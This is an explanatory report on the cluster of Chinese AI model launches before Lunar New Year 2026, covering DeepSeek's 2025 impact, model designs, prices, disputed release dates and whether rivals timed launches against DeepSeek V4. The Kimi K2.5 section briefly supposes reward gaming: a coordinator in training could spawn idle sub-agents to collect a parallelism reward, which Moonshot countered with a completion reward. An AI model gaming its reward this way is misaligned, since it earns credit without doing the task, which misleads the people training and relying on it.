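# GLM-5 and China's Lunar New Year 2026 AI model launches

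## DeepSeek's 2025 breakout and the companies that faced its return

GLM-5 is a large language model, the kind of AI system that powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Beijing company Zhipu, which goes by Z.ai abroad, released it in February 2026, less than a week before the Lunar New Year. ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba also released major models in the same few weeks. Much of the press attributed the cluster of launches to DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that had not yet released its own next model. DeepSeek's cheap and capable models had startled the technology industry around the previous Lunar New Year, and its rivals now hoped to draw the attention themselves, or at least to avoid being surprised again, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock* (2026). DeepSeek did not release V4 until 24 April.

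Three things about those weeks are in dispute: whether the companies picked their dates because of DeepSeek, whether any of the launches amounted to a second "DeepSeek moment", and whether competition among the Chinese companies changed in a way that outlasted the holiday. A "DeepSeek moment" is a launch that changes how users, investors and rivals outside China see Chinese AI.

### Some terms

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model continues text well. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. When someone sends a request to a chatbot, the software breaks it into tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word, and the model produces its reply one token at a time. Running a trained model is called inference. Each request uses computing power, which is why companies usually charge developers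 by the token. The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. A large window could hold an entire train timetable along with a question about it. A model works as an agent when it uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as looking up trains, finding that one has sold out, trying the next and booking a seat.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The railway could install one on its own computers without paying the developer for each answer. Many press reports call such models "open source", a term that in software properly refers to a program's source code.

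### January 2025

DeepSeek was founded in 2023. Its controlling shareholder, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, and few people outside China had heard of either. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. It released a free chatbot app built on V3 on 10 January 2025, and R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on 20 January. Some reports from the time treat V3 and the app as one release and date the model to January. On 27 January the app passed ChatGPT to become the top-rated free application in Apple's US store, according to Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025).

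Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on, lost $593 billion in market value the same day, according to *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, Reuters). Its shares fell just under 17%, and the loss was more than double the previous one-day record for any company on Wall Street. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%.

Investors were reacting to two of DeepSeek's claims about cost. Its researchers had written that training V3 took less than $6 million and used Nvidia's H800, a chip less powerful than the ones Washington was trying to keep out of China. Others disputed this. The company also said that R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than OpenAI's comparable model, o1, depending on the task. If good models could be this cheap to train and use, the world might need fewer Nvidia chips, power stations and data centres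 than investors had assumed.

None of this was new that Monday, since R1 had been out for a week and the V3 paper for a month, but more people were now paying attention. At least one large Nvidia shareholder, quoted by Carew and colleagues, thought the selloff was an overreaction and a chance to buy.

The number of people who used the app is harder to establish. KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January* gives an average of 22.2 million daily users for the month, using figures from the tracker Aicpb.com, against 17 million for ByteDance's Doubao and 53.2 million for ChatGPT. TrendForce's *China's DeepSeek Hits 20M Daily Active Users, Reaching 40% of ChatGPT's Base* (2025) gives almost the same number, but as the daily level the app had reached after 20 days. The second reading is more likely, because an app whose downloads grew as DeepSeek's did can hardly have averaged 22 million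 users a day across January. Another tracker, QuestMobile, counted only about 285,000 downloads in the week of 13 to 19 January and then 110 million in total by 9 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch*.

KrASIA reported that only about 31% of DeepSeek's users were in China. If that share held for daily use, perhaps 7 million people a day were opening the app there at the end of January, well below Doubao's total. DeepSeek's early lead over Doubao therefore probably came from users abroad, where it had most of its initial success.

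### Why Chinese rivals had the most to lose

American companies, chipmakers most of all, lost market value. DeepSeek's Chinese competitors faced a more direct problem because they sold the same kind of product to the same customers.

DeepSeek's Chinese competitors already knew about its low prices. Its earlier model, V2, had set off a price war in China in 2024, after which Liang said that the company had "accidentally" become the industry's catfish, the fish that stirs up all the others in the tank. The Korea Times' *Open-source models and fresh funding* (2025) recounts this and describes V3 and R1 as raising an existential question for many Chinese model makers. A company can undercut a competitor's low price, at least for a while, but open weights are harder to counter because any customer with suitable computers can run the model without buying it from anyone. Even Baidu, which had launched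 China's first rival to ChatGPT, had put R1 into its own search engine by March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported.

The start-ups were already struggling when DeepSeek gave away a strong model. Osawa's *DeepSeek's Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles* describes six of the best known, including Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, as facing a test of survival after two years of building their own general-purpose models. The analyst Grace Shao told The Korea Times that many had begun to turn towards consumer apps, hoping to make money the way Chinese mobile internet companies had. She added that a strong model is still the foundation of the business.

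DeepSeek's breakout also coincided with Lunar New Year, which fell on 29 January in 2025, two days after the Nvidia crash. Most people in China were off work, at home and on their phones, and DeepSeek was the one AI company in the news. The people who might have released a competing product were on holiday too.

### How they answered

ByteDance updated its flagship model on 22 January, two days after DeepSeek released R1, and said it beat OpenAI's o1 on AIME, a mathematics test. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5-Max on Lunar New Year's Day and said it outperformed DeepSeek's V3, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model "almost across the board". In *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3*, Baptista (2025) took the unusual date as a sign of the pressure DeepSeek was putting on its domestic competitors.

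That seems right, but both companies must have had these models well advanced before R1 appeared, because nobody plans, trains and tests a flagship model in two days, or in nine. DeepSeek could have affected when they released the models and which rival they named in the announcement, but probably not much else. This qualification also matters for 2026.

Baidu took longer to respond but changed more. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's own service, were the only viable path. In mid-February 2025 Baidu announced that its chatbot would become free on 1 April and that its next model, Ernie 4.5, would be open from 30 June. That same week, Li told an audience in Dubai that openness spreads a technology faster because it makes people curious enough to try it. *China's Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source*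 (Mo and Goh) compares the chatbots' monthly users that January: 78.6 million for Doubao, 33.7 million for DeepSeek and 13 million for Baidu's Ernie Bot. Baidu dropped the chatbot's fees in March, ahead of schedule, and released Ernie 4.5 openly at the end of June, which SiliconANGLE (2025) covered as a break with the company's proprietary habits.

A year later, a Reuters story in the Gulf Times reported that Baidu and others had opened their models "within days" of DeepSeek's rise in the App Store. Baidu took 18 days to announce that it would do so and five months to release the model. The story also oversimplifies DeepSeek's influence. Alibaba's Qwen models were open, and popular with developers abroad, before DeepSeek's were. MiniMax published its first open model in January 2025, after V3 but apparently before the uproar over R1, though its founder, Yan Junjie, later said that given another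 chance "I would have chosen open-source from day one". Baidu is a clearer example of DeepSeek's influence, since Li had been arguing against open source.

The Korea Times reported in March 2025 that the remaining start-ups were taking different paths. Moonshot had released a reasoning model, K1.5, at the same time as R1, but it drew far less attention. Zhipu raised 1 billion yuan ($140 million), partly from the city government of Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home town, and released more of its models openly. Baichuan narrowed its focus to medicine. 01.AI stopped training large models and moved several of its staff to Alibaba's cloud business.

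### The holiday as a launch date

The Lunar New Year holiday, or Spring Festival, would attract launches even without DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026) compares it to a product deadline, with technology companies rushing to ship before everyone leaves because a good release will fill the news while the whole country is at home scrolling through social media. Pan and Goh report for Reuters that the festival is one of the most important times of year for Chinese technology companies to promote consumer AI products.

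Companies spend heavily to reach that audience. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together set aside about 4.5 billion yuan for giveaways around the 2026 holiday, according to ChinaTalk. ByteDance's cloud division became the exclusive AI cloud partner for the televised New Year gala, one of the country's most-watched broadcasts. KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead* reports that Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, held the gala partnership in 2019 and 2021.

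Lunar New Year fell on Tuesday 17 February in 2026. The official holiday ran from Sunday 15 February to Monday 23 February, with Saturday 14 February as a working day to compensate, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *9 Days off in a Row For Upcoming Spring Festival Holiday* (2026). At nine days, it was the longest Spring Festival holiday so far. The State Council had published the dates on 4 November 2025, according to China Briefing's *China 2026 Public Holiday Schedule*, so companies had more than three months to plan around them. A release in the second week of February would therefore be expected whether or not a company was worried about DeepSeek.

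### The companies in early 2026

Three of DeepSeek's competitors are giants that can pay for AI with money from their other businesses. ByteDance owns TikTok and Douyin, and its Doubao was China's most popular AI app going into the holiday, with 155.2 million weekly users, according to QuestMobile figures reported by the Gulf Times. Alibaba runs shopping sites and a large cloud business, and makes the Qwen models and a chatbot app of the same name. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, has a family of models called Hunyuan and a chatbot called Yuanbao. Alibaba and Tencent are also investors in the start-up Zhipu, and Alibaba bought into the share offering of another start-up, MiniMax.

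Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it, stayed private. On the last day of 2025, its founder, Yang Zhilin, wrote to staff that private markets were still the more efficient source of money for an AI start-up, according to a timeline in Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). In August 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported that DeepSeek was also seeking private investment, $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion.

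MiniMax, based in Shanghai, focuses on consumers and overseas markets. Its founder, Yan, came from the AI company SenseTime. Its best-known products are Hailuo, which generates video, and Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters. More than 70% of its revenue comes from overseas, according to TechNode's *MiniMax lists in Hong Kong as largest IPO* (2026).

Zhipu had built nearly the opposite business. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019 out of the computer science department's Knowledge Engineering Laboratory, and for years it mainly served Chinese institutions. Backing from several local government funds helped it win contracts from state-owned enterprises, which prefer custom-built systems to public cloud services, as a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore explains. Systems installed on customers' own premises made up 84.5% of revenue in 2024 and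 73.7% in 2025, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's legal name at the time.

Zhipu's revenue from installing models on customers' own servers doubled in 2025, to 534 million yuan, although in theory this was the business that open weights threatened most. A state-owned company could install DeepSeek's model instead for the price of the hardware and some engineering. Perhaps Zhipu's customers were paying for the engineering. Zhipu also built up a cloud business that year, selling developers access to its models by the token or by subscription. A new model affects that business much sooner, because a developer can switch in an afternoon.

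Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised $558 million; MiniMax followed a day later and raised $620 million. (Some reports give higher figures. Zhipu raised about HK$633 million more in February, when its underwriters used an option to buy extra shares, according to a filing by Knowledge Atlas Technology, and TechNode's figure of HK$5.54 billion for MiniMax matches the base HK$4.8 billion plus a similar 15%.) Both companies' shares rose immediately. Five weeks before the Lunar New Year holiday, they now had public investors to impress as well as users. Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* reports that Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, promised in a letter to employees on the day of the listing that GLM-5 was coming soon.

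## The models released between late January and New Year's Eve

Chinese companies released eight major models in the three weeks before Lunar New Year. Six came out between 11 February and New Year's Eve, 16 February. Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 generate video, and the rest are language models.

Most of the language models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. These models therefore have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number largely determines how much computing each token takes. Developers pay one price for the tokens they send ("in") and a higher one for the tokens the model writes ("out").

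| Date (2026) | Model | Maker | Purpose | Parameters (active) | Weights | Launch price (US$ per million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Coding, images and video, office work | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Open | Top subscription $1,908 a year |
| Early February | Kling 3.0 | Kuaishou | Video generation | – | Closed | – |
| 11 February, announced in China on the 12th | GLM-5 | Zhipu | Coding and long agent tasks | 744 billion (40 billion) | Open | 1.00 in, 3.20 out |
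| 11–12 February | M2.5 | MiniMax | Coding and office work | 230 billion (10 billion), as for M2 | Open | 0.15 in, 1.20 out; fast version 0.30 in, 2.40 out |
| 12 February | Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | Video generation | – | Closed | – |
| 14 February | Doubao Seed 2.0 | ByteDance | Chatbot, documents, coding | – | Closed | Pro: about 0.47 in, 2.37 out |
| 16 February | Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | Images and video, coding, agents | 397 billion (17 billion) | Open | Free to download |
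| 16 February | Ling-2.5-1T | Ant Group | Language model | 1 trillion | – | – |

Reuters also lists several smaller releases from the same week, including a compressed Tencent model for phones, a desktop assistant from NetEase Youdao, a robot model from the start-up Dexmal, and Spark X2, which iFlytek trained entirely on Chinese-made chips.

### Why the dates differ

Published dates for most of these launches vary by a day or so. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* gives 27 January as the model's official release date, and Caixin's *Moonshot AI Gets More Into Agents With New Model* (2026) also reports that the company announced it that Tuesday. ChinaTalk and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5* (2026) both give 26 January. The time difference probably explains the discrepancy for Kimi K2.5, since Beijing is 16 hours ahead of California in winter and anything published there before 4 p.m. on a Tuesday is dated Monday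 in California.

The same thing probably happened with Doubao Seed 2.0, which ChinaTalk puts on 13 February and ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) on 14 February. (ByteDance must have edited that page afterwards, because it gives the model's rank on a leaderboard as of 16 February.)

Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen 3.5 on 16 February. The programmer Simon Willison blogged about it on the 17th, and SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5* notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis also uses the 17th. Time zones cannot explain the difference, because the American date is the later one. Willison and Artificial Analysis may have got to the model a day late.

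GLM-5 came out in stages. Reuters reported its release on Wednesday 11 February, citing a company press release. Willison's *GLM-5* (2026), a post dated the same day, described the weights as already available on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. Zhipu announced the model on the Chinese social network Weibo on Thursday. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026) and GMT8 Press' *Wisepilot open-sourced GLM-5, confirming its previous anonymous appearance on OpenRouter* (2026) both treat Thursday as the official release date. "Wisepilot" is a mistranslation of Zhipu. As the GMT8 Press headline indicates, developers had already been using GLM-5 under another name on OpenRouter, a service that gives them access to many companies' models.

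MiniMax did something similar with M2.5, so its launch can be given three different dates. The company put the model on its overseas agent website on Wednesday evening, ChinaTalk dates the release to Thursday, and Longport reports that MiniMax published its price comparisons on Friday 13 February.

Sources disagree on when ByteDance released Seedance 2.0. Reuters reported on 11 February that ByteDance had released it "last week", while Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026) and a later Reuters story both give 12 February. Some users presumably had an early version before the official launch. Kling 3.0 came out a few days before that early version.

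### Kimi K2.5

Moonshot's K2 models could read only text (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*). K2.5 also accepts images and video. Moonshot built it by continuing to train K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual material.

Much of Moonshot's marketing for K2.5 is about front-end development, which means building the parts of a website or app that people see. A developer can give K2.5 a video of a website and ask for code that reproduces it. The model can then look at the page it has built and correct the mistakes. Moonshot released a coding tool, Kimi Code, to go with the model.

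The more unusual feature is what Moonshot calls an agent swarm. K2.5 can split a job among as many as 100 sub-agents working at the same time, whereas an ordinary agent does one thing after another. The DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* gives the example of finding the top three YouTube channels in each of 100 fields. K2.5 creates one sub-agent per field and collects the answers in a spreadsheet.

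Moonshot trained the coordinator by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Moonshot AI gives the reward as a sum of three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures how well the whole task was done. A coordinator in training can easily end up doing all the work itself, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for creating sub-agents. The coordinator could exploit that reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so only $r_{\text{perf}}$ counted by the end of training.

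Moonshot also changed how it counted steps. At each stage, it added the coordinator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent and ignored the others. Ten sub-agents that each take 20 steps in parallel therefore count as 20 steps instead of 200, and splitting up a job lowers the count only if it shortens the longest piece.

According to Moonshot, the swarm completes large searches up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. That is a modest speedup for up to 100 sub-agents, and it doesn't save money, because each sub-agent uses its own tokens. The swarm was still in beta at launch, with free credits for customers on the higher subscription tiers. ChinaTalk lists the top tier at $1,908 a year, compared with $1,500 for MiniMax's and $960 for the first year of Zhipu's, though the plans may not include the same amount of use.

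Moonshot seems to have bet that professionals would pay well for a model that handled many kinds of work. It still released the weights under a modified MIT licence, which is permissive, though few customers have the hardware to run a trillion-parameter model themselves.

### MiniMax M2.5 and the price of an hour

MiniMax focused on a small, cheap model for coding and office work. M2, the first in the series, has 230 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, according to another DeepLearning.AI article, *Open-Weights Coding Leader*. M2.5 was the third version in three and a half months.

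MiniMax, a company best known for generated video and chats with fictional characters, trained M2.5 by reinforcement learning in hundreds of thousands of practice environments. It turned most of its employees' tasks into such environments. MiniMax says M2.5 now completes 30% of the company's tasks unaided and writes 80% of its new code.

The company advertised M2.5 as "intelligence too cheap to meter", adapting a phrase once used about nuclear power, and said that running it for an hour at 100 tokens a second costs $1. The fast version, M2.5-Lightning, has a list price of $2.40 per million output tokens, so the 360,000 tokens generated in that hour would cost 86 cents. The remaining 14 cents would pay for roughly 450,000 input tokens at $0.30 per million.

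Agents often read far more than that. MiniMax tested M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and reported an average of 3.52 million tokens and 22.8 minutes per problem. At 100 tokens a second, the model can write at most about 137,000 tokens in that time, so nearly all of the 3.52 million must be text it read. At Lightning's list prices, an average problem would cost about $1.34, or about $3.50 an hour.

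The real bill would be lower because MiniMax supports caching, which usually means a discount on text the server has already processed. An agent resends much of the same text at every step, so caching could plausibly bring the cost back towards $1. The podcaster Alex Volkov put M2.5 at about 15 cents a task against $3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax's new open M2.5 and M2.5 Lightning near state-of-the-art*. His figures put M2.5 at about a twentieth of the cost of Opus 4.6 per task, while MiniMax itself puts it at a tenth.

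MiniMax also said that $10,000 would keep four copies of M2.5 running for a year. That is roughly true, but only for the slower version, which produces 50 tokens a second and costs $0.30 an hour. Four copies of it would cost $10,512 a year, while four copies of the faster version, at $1 an hour, would cost $35,040. The claim that M2.5 costs a tenth to a twentieth as much as the leading American models is also based on the slower version, and it compares only the price of output tokens.

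### Qwen 3.5

With Qwen 3.5, Alibaba tried to combine Moonshot's breadth with MiniMax's low cost. The model reads text, images and up to two hours of video, supports 201 languages and dialects, and can operate the screen of a phone or computer. Alibaba argued that cost, rather than capability, stopped most teams from turning a trial of such a model into a product.

The model has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion per token. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* reports that the model performs about as well as the company's earlier Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, and generates text 8.6 times as fast with a context of 32,000 tokens and 19 times as fast with 256,000. The advantage grows with length because many of the model's layers keep a running summary of the text so far instead of looking back at every earlier token, as a standard model's layers do. This matters more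 for agents, which accumulate long contexts, than for a chatbot that answers one short question.

Alibaba's announcement gives "Qwen3.5-Plus" as another name for the open model, while Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, counts two models, one open and one proprietary. Both descriptions make some sense, because Alibaba Cloud describes Plus as the version it hosts, with a million-token context window and built-in tools. Alibaba was giving away the model and selling the service around it. That is a reasonable bet for a company with a large cloud business, since many customers who try the free model will need to rent computers to run it.

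### Doubao Seed 2.0

ByteDance kept Doubao Seed 2.0 closed. The family, named after the company's Seed research team, includes Pro, Lite and Mini for general use and Code for programming. ByteDance added Pro to the Doubao app immediately, under "expert" mode. Other companies can buy access to all four models through Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service.

ByteDance found that the largest share of business customers' requests to its earlier models involved pulling information out of complex charts and documents. For Seed 2.0, it therefore worked on reading images and long documents, and on following instructions with many steps. It also reported significant progress in writing complete programs, but said the model still had room to improve on some difficult benchmarks compared with the world's top models.

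ByteDance also tried to attract programmers by building the Code model into TRAE, its editor for writing software with AI help. According to ChinaTalk, anyone who prefers a different editor has to connect the model through a paid developer account. ChinaTalk read this as an attempt to build a whole ecosystem for AI coding while programmers' habits are still changing. The plan may have been limited to China at first, since a ChinaTalk reader who downloaded TRAE found only Western models in it.

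*China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'* (Baptista, 2026) reports ByteDance's claim that Pro matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at roughly a tenth of the cost. Pro's list prices were higher than that, at roughly a sixth to a quarter of theirs. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models* puts Pro at about $0.47 per million input tokens and $2.37 per million output tokens, compared with $1.75 and $14 for GPT-5.2 and starting prices of $2 and $12 for Gemini 3 Pro. Pro did cost about a tenth as much as Claude Opus 4.5, which was priced at $5 and $25.

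### Where GLM-5's price stood

Zhipu aimed GLM-5 at programmers, particularly for long jobs that an agent carries out on its own. Unlike K2.5 and Qwen 3.5, it reads only text. Zhipu charged more for it than for its predecessor, GLM-4.7, and raised the price of its coding subscription the same week. Zhipu's price list, *Pricing*, shows GLM-5 at $1.00 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens, up 67% and 45% from $0.60 and $2.20 for GLM-4.7.

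The Hugging Face article *GLM-5* calls this "quite pricey" for a Chinese model, though still a fifth of Claude Opus 4.6's price for input tokens and about an eighth for output tokens. The hour of use that MiniMax prices at $1, with 450,000 input tokens and 360,000 output tokens, would cost about $1.60 at GLM-5's prices and a little over $11 at Opus 4.6's. Zhipu was therefore charging developers abroad noticeably more than MiniMax or ByteDance, but far less than Anthropic.

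The price gap was much narrower inside China, at least with ByteDance. SmartBrain API's *z-ai/glm-5* (2026), from a platform run by the Chinese internet company 360, lists GLM-5 at 4 yuan per million input tokens and 18 yuan per million output tokens. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro costs 3.2 yuan and 16 yuan, according to Huanqiu's *字节跳动发布豆包大模型2.0,主打真实世界复杂任务执行力* (2026). The Doubao prices apply only to requests of up to 32,000 tokens, and longer requests, which agents often need, have separate rates. A Chinese programmer choosing between the two models would probably have cared more about code quality than price.

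Zhipu could raise the price of GLM-5 even though anyone can download it for free, because most developers would have to pay somebody to run it. The weights take up 1.51 terabytes, as Willison notes, and the Hugging Face article estimates that running even a compressed version takes at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Developers could pay another company instead of Zhipu, though, because the MIT licence allows any cloud company to offer GLM-5 and to charge less.

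## Reports and statements on whether the launches were timed against DeepSeek

Bloomberg made the strongest claim, writing on 12 February that start-ups and giants were "rushing out products to preempt an expected release from DeepSeek". The Star in Malaysia ran the story as *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt China's AI model race ahead of New Year*. Two days later, Reuters wrote more cautiously that the companies hoped to steal the spotlight, or at least to avoid another surprise.

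A company that only wanted to avoid another surprise could have remembered January 2025 and had something ready by the holiday without hearing anything about V4. One that wanted to pre-empt V4 must also have believed that V4 was about to appear and moved its own launch because of it.

Neither agency quoted anyone at a company who gave either reason. Bloomberg quoted a fund manager, Xiadong Bao of Edmond de Rothschild Asset Management, who called the launches a Spring Festival for Chinese models ahead of the real one, but he was describing the crowding, not explaining it. Reuters also gave different motives in different stories. In *Chinese AI startup Zhipu releases new flagship model GLM-5*, published on 11 February, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were launching models to profit from the country's AI boom and to catch up with American rivals. That story does not mention DeepSeek.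 Another Reuters story, in the Gulf Times, described the companies as "vying" with DeepSeek, and added that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek had announced no dates and did not respond to a request for comment. On 13 February the World Internet Conference (2026) published an article saying the companies wanted a DeepSeek moment of their own, which is a reason to imitate DeepSeek but not necessarily to launch before it.

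The reporters therefore probably inferred for themselves that the companies were trying to pre-empt DeepSeek. They could still be right, since reporters talk to many people in the industry whom they never quote. The newsletter Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026) argued that the timing "wasn't coincidental" because V4 was rumoured to arrive before the holiday and no company could risk waiting. That argument depends on what the companies had heard about V4 and when they heard it.

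### What rivals could have known

DeepSeek's competitors had known for at least a month that it was working on its next major model. The Information, an American technology news site, reported on 10 December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing the model on smuggled Nvidia chips. On 9 January 2026 the site reported that DeepSeek would launch V4 "in the coming weeks", citing two people with direct knowledge of the plan. They also said that V4 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at coding in DeepSeek's internal tests. According to a summary of the report by Digital Today, DeepSeek planned to release V4 around Lunar New Year, though the schedule could change.

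Reuters could not immediately verify The Information's report, according to CGTN's *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026). Most later mentions of a mid-February V4 seem to come from that same report and its two sources. Five weeks after it appeared, Bloomberg wrote that "the industry anticipates" the release.

Apparently independent evidence appeared on about 20 January, the anniversary of R1, when developers found an unfamiliar name, "MODEL1", in an update to FlashMLA, DeepSeek's library of code for running its models faster on Nvidia chips. The name appears 28 times in the repository's 114 files, according to *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4* (Gülen, 2026). According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026), developers took MODEL1 for a new design because the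 code lists it next to "V32", the label for the existing V3.2, and treats the two differently. For instance, the two models differ in how they lay out their cache (the working memory a model keeps of the text so far) and in how they skip over parts of that text.

This is good evidence that DeepSeek was preparing software for a model unlike V3.2, but not of when the model would launch, because the reported code doesn't refer to a date. Gülen nonetheless wrote that the discovery pointed to a mid-February launch. That date had come from The Information, and the code made it seem better supported than it was.

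The most accurate forecast appeared in late January and got less attention. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year*, the South China Morning Post reported that Zhipu and MiniMax would both update their flagship models within two weeks. A source told the newspaper to expect only a smaller update from DeepSeek, and said that the company's next major model would have a trillion parameters and that its growing size had delayed training.

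Nearly all of this was right. The Decoder's article mentions Kimi K2.5 as already out, so the two weeks ended between 10 and 14 February, and GLM-5 and M2.5 were both released on the 11th or 12th. DeepSeek released a smaller update, and V4 did not come out until April. DeepSeek's competitors could also have found this out in January, since a newspaper had.

Longport's *Is the new model from DeepSeek here?* (2026) describes a 10 February research note in which the bank Nomura still expected V4 in mid-February. Zhipu executives following the news that week could have found support for expecting a mid-February release or for doubting it.

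### DeepSeek's chatbot update

On 11 February, the day Zhipu released GLM-5, some of DeepSeek's users found a new model in its app. The model's context window was 1 million tokens, up from 128,000, which is enough to hold a whole book. An official DeepSeek account told a group of developers that the company was testing a new structure for long texts on its website and in its app, according to AAStocks' *DeepSeek Testing New Long-Text Model Structure With Unchanged API Service*. Developers who paid to use DeepSeek's API still got V3.2, with a 128,000-token window.

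TrendForce reported that the new model's knowledge extended to May 2025, compared with July 2024 for the old one, but that it still could not interpret images. When Longport's writer asked the chatbot what it was, it replied that it was probably not V4. That reply is weak evidence, since a language model can identify its own version only from what its developers have put into its training or instructions. ChinaTalk thought users might be seeing a test of V4, and noted that DeepSeek had still announced nothing official by 18 February. V4 did have a million-token window when Muller (2026), in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, reported its release, so the guess may have been right.

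Zhipu cannot have been responding to DeepSeek's update, despite the coincidence of dates, because developers had been trying GLM-5 under another name since the weekend before. ByteDance and Alibaba launched a few days after the update and could in principle have reacted to it, but reports of their mid-February plans had been appearing since January. There is also no evidence for the equally plausible idea that DeepSeek was the one reacting, and released part of its unfinished work to avoid entering the holiday with nothing new.

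### If the aim was to pre-empt DeepSeek

If companies had been trying to launch before V4, at least some should have moved their launches earlier after 9 January, when the report of a mid-February release came out. They should have hurried less once they heard that V4 was late. The effect should have been strongest among the companies whose products V4 most threatened.

The last of these fits best, because V4 was supposed to excel at coding, DeepSeek usually releases its weights, and Zhipu and MiniMax both launched open-weight coding models that week. Recode China AI thought MiniMax had probably timed M2.5 to respond to the momentum of the other launches, "and possibly DeepSeek V4 specifically". The South China Morning Post had called the coming model M2.2, but MiniMax released it, or something like it, as M2.5, an odd detail that supports Recode's view. MiniMax may have chosen the higher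 number because the model turned out better than expected, or because a modest one looked unwise in a week with so many launches.

A desire to launch before DeepSeek is a much weaker explanation for the timing of Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0. DeepSeek had no video generator, so the two models would have competed with V4 for news coverage but not for customers.

Nobody has shown that any company moved a launch date because of DeepSeek, and there is some evidence that Zhipu did not. Its founder, Tang Jie, promised GLM-5 "soon" in a letter released just after the company's shares began trading on 8 January, as TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company centered on AGI foundation* (2026) confirms. The Information's article went online about a day and a half later, on the evening of 9 January, Beijing time. Zhipu had therefore publicly committed to an early GLM-5 release before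 the public had any date for V4. Tang may have heard about the V4 date privately, however, and Zhipu could still have brought the launch forward after promising it "soon".

DeepSeek's failure to release V4 in February does not count against the claim, since a false rumour can make people hurry as much as a true one. The South China Morning Post's report is harder to reconcile with the claim, because Zhipu had no need to rush if it believed the report. A February without V4 could plausibly have been an even better time to launch, since DeepSeek's audience was waiting and DeepSeek had nothing to show them. But if a company had a reason to launch whether or not V4 was coming, the claim no longer predicts anything.

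### If the aim was the holiday

A company aiming at the holiday would likely launch shortly before it or at its start in any year, whether or not it expected DeepSeek to act. It would likely also advertise consumer products heavily.

The release dates closely match the holiday calendar. GLM-5 and M2.5 came out in the last full working week before the holiday. ByteDance released Doubao Seed 2.0 on Saturday 14 February, the last working day before the break. Alibaba and Ant Group released their models on Lunar New Year's Eve, after the holiday had begun.

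The pattern also existed before DeepSeek was famous. Fortune (2025) reported on 28 January 2025 that many Chinese companies had been updating their models in the weeks before that year's holiday. Most must have planned those updates before R1 came out. Recode China AI, however, describes the weeks before Lunar New Year as a time when Chinese companies normally wind down and let employees rest. That may be true of Chinese companies in general, but the 2025 updates, though from only one earlier year, support ChinaTalk's description of the holiday as a launch deadline for AI companies.

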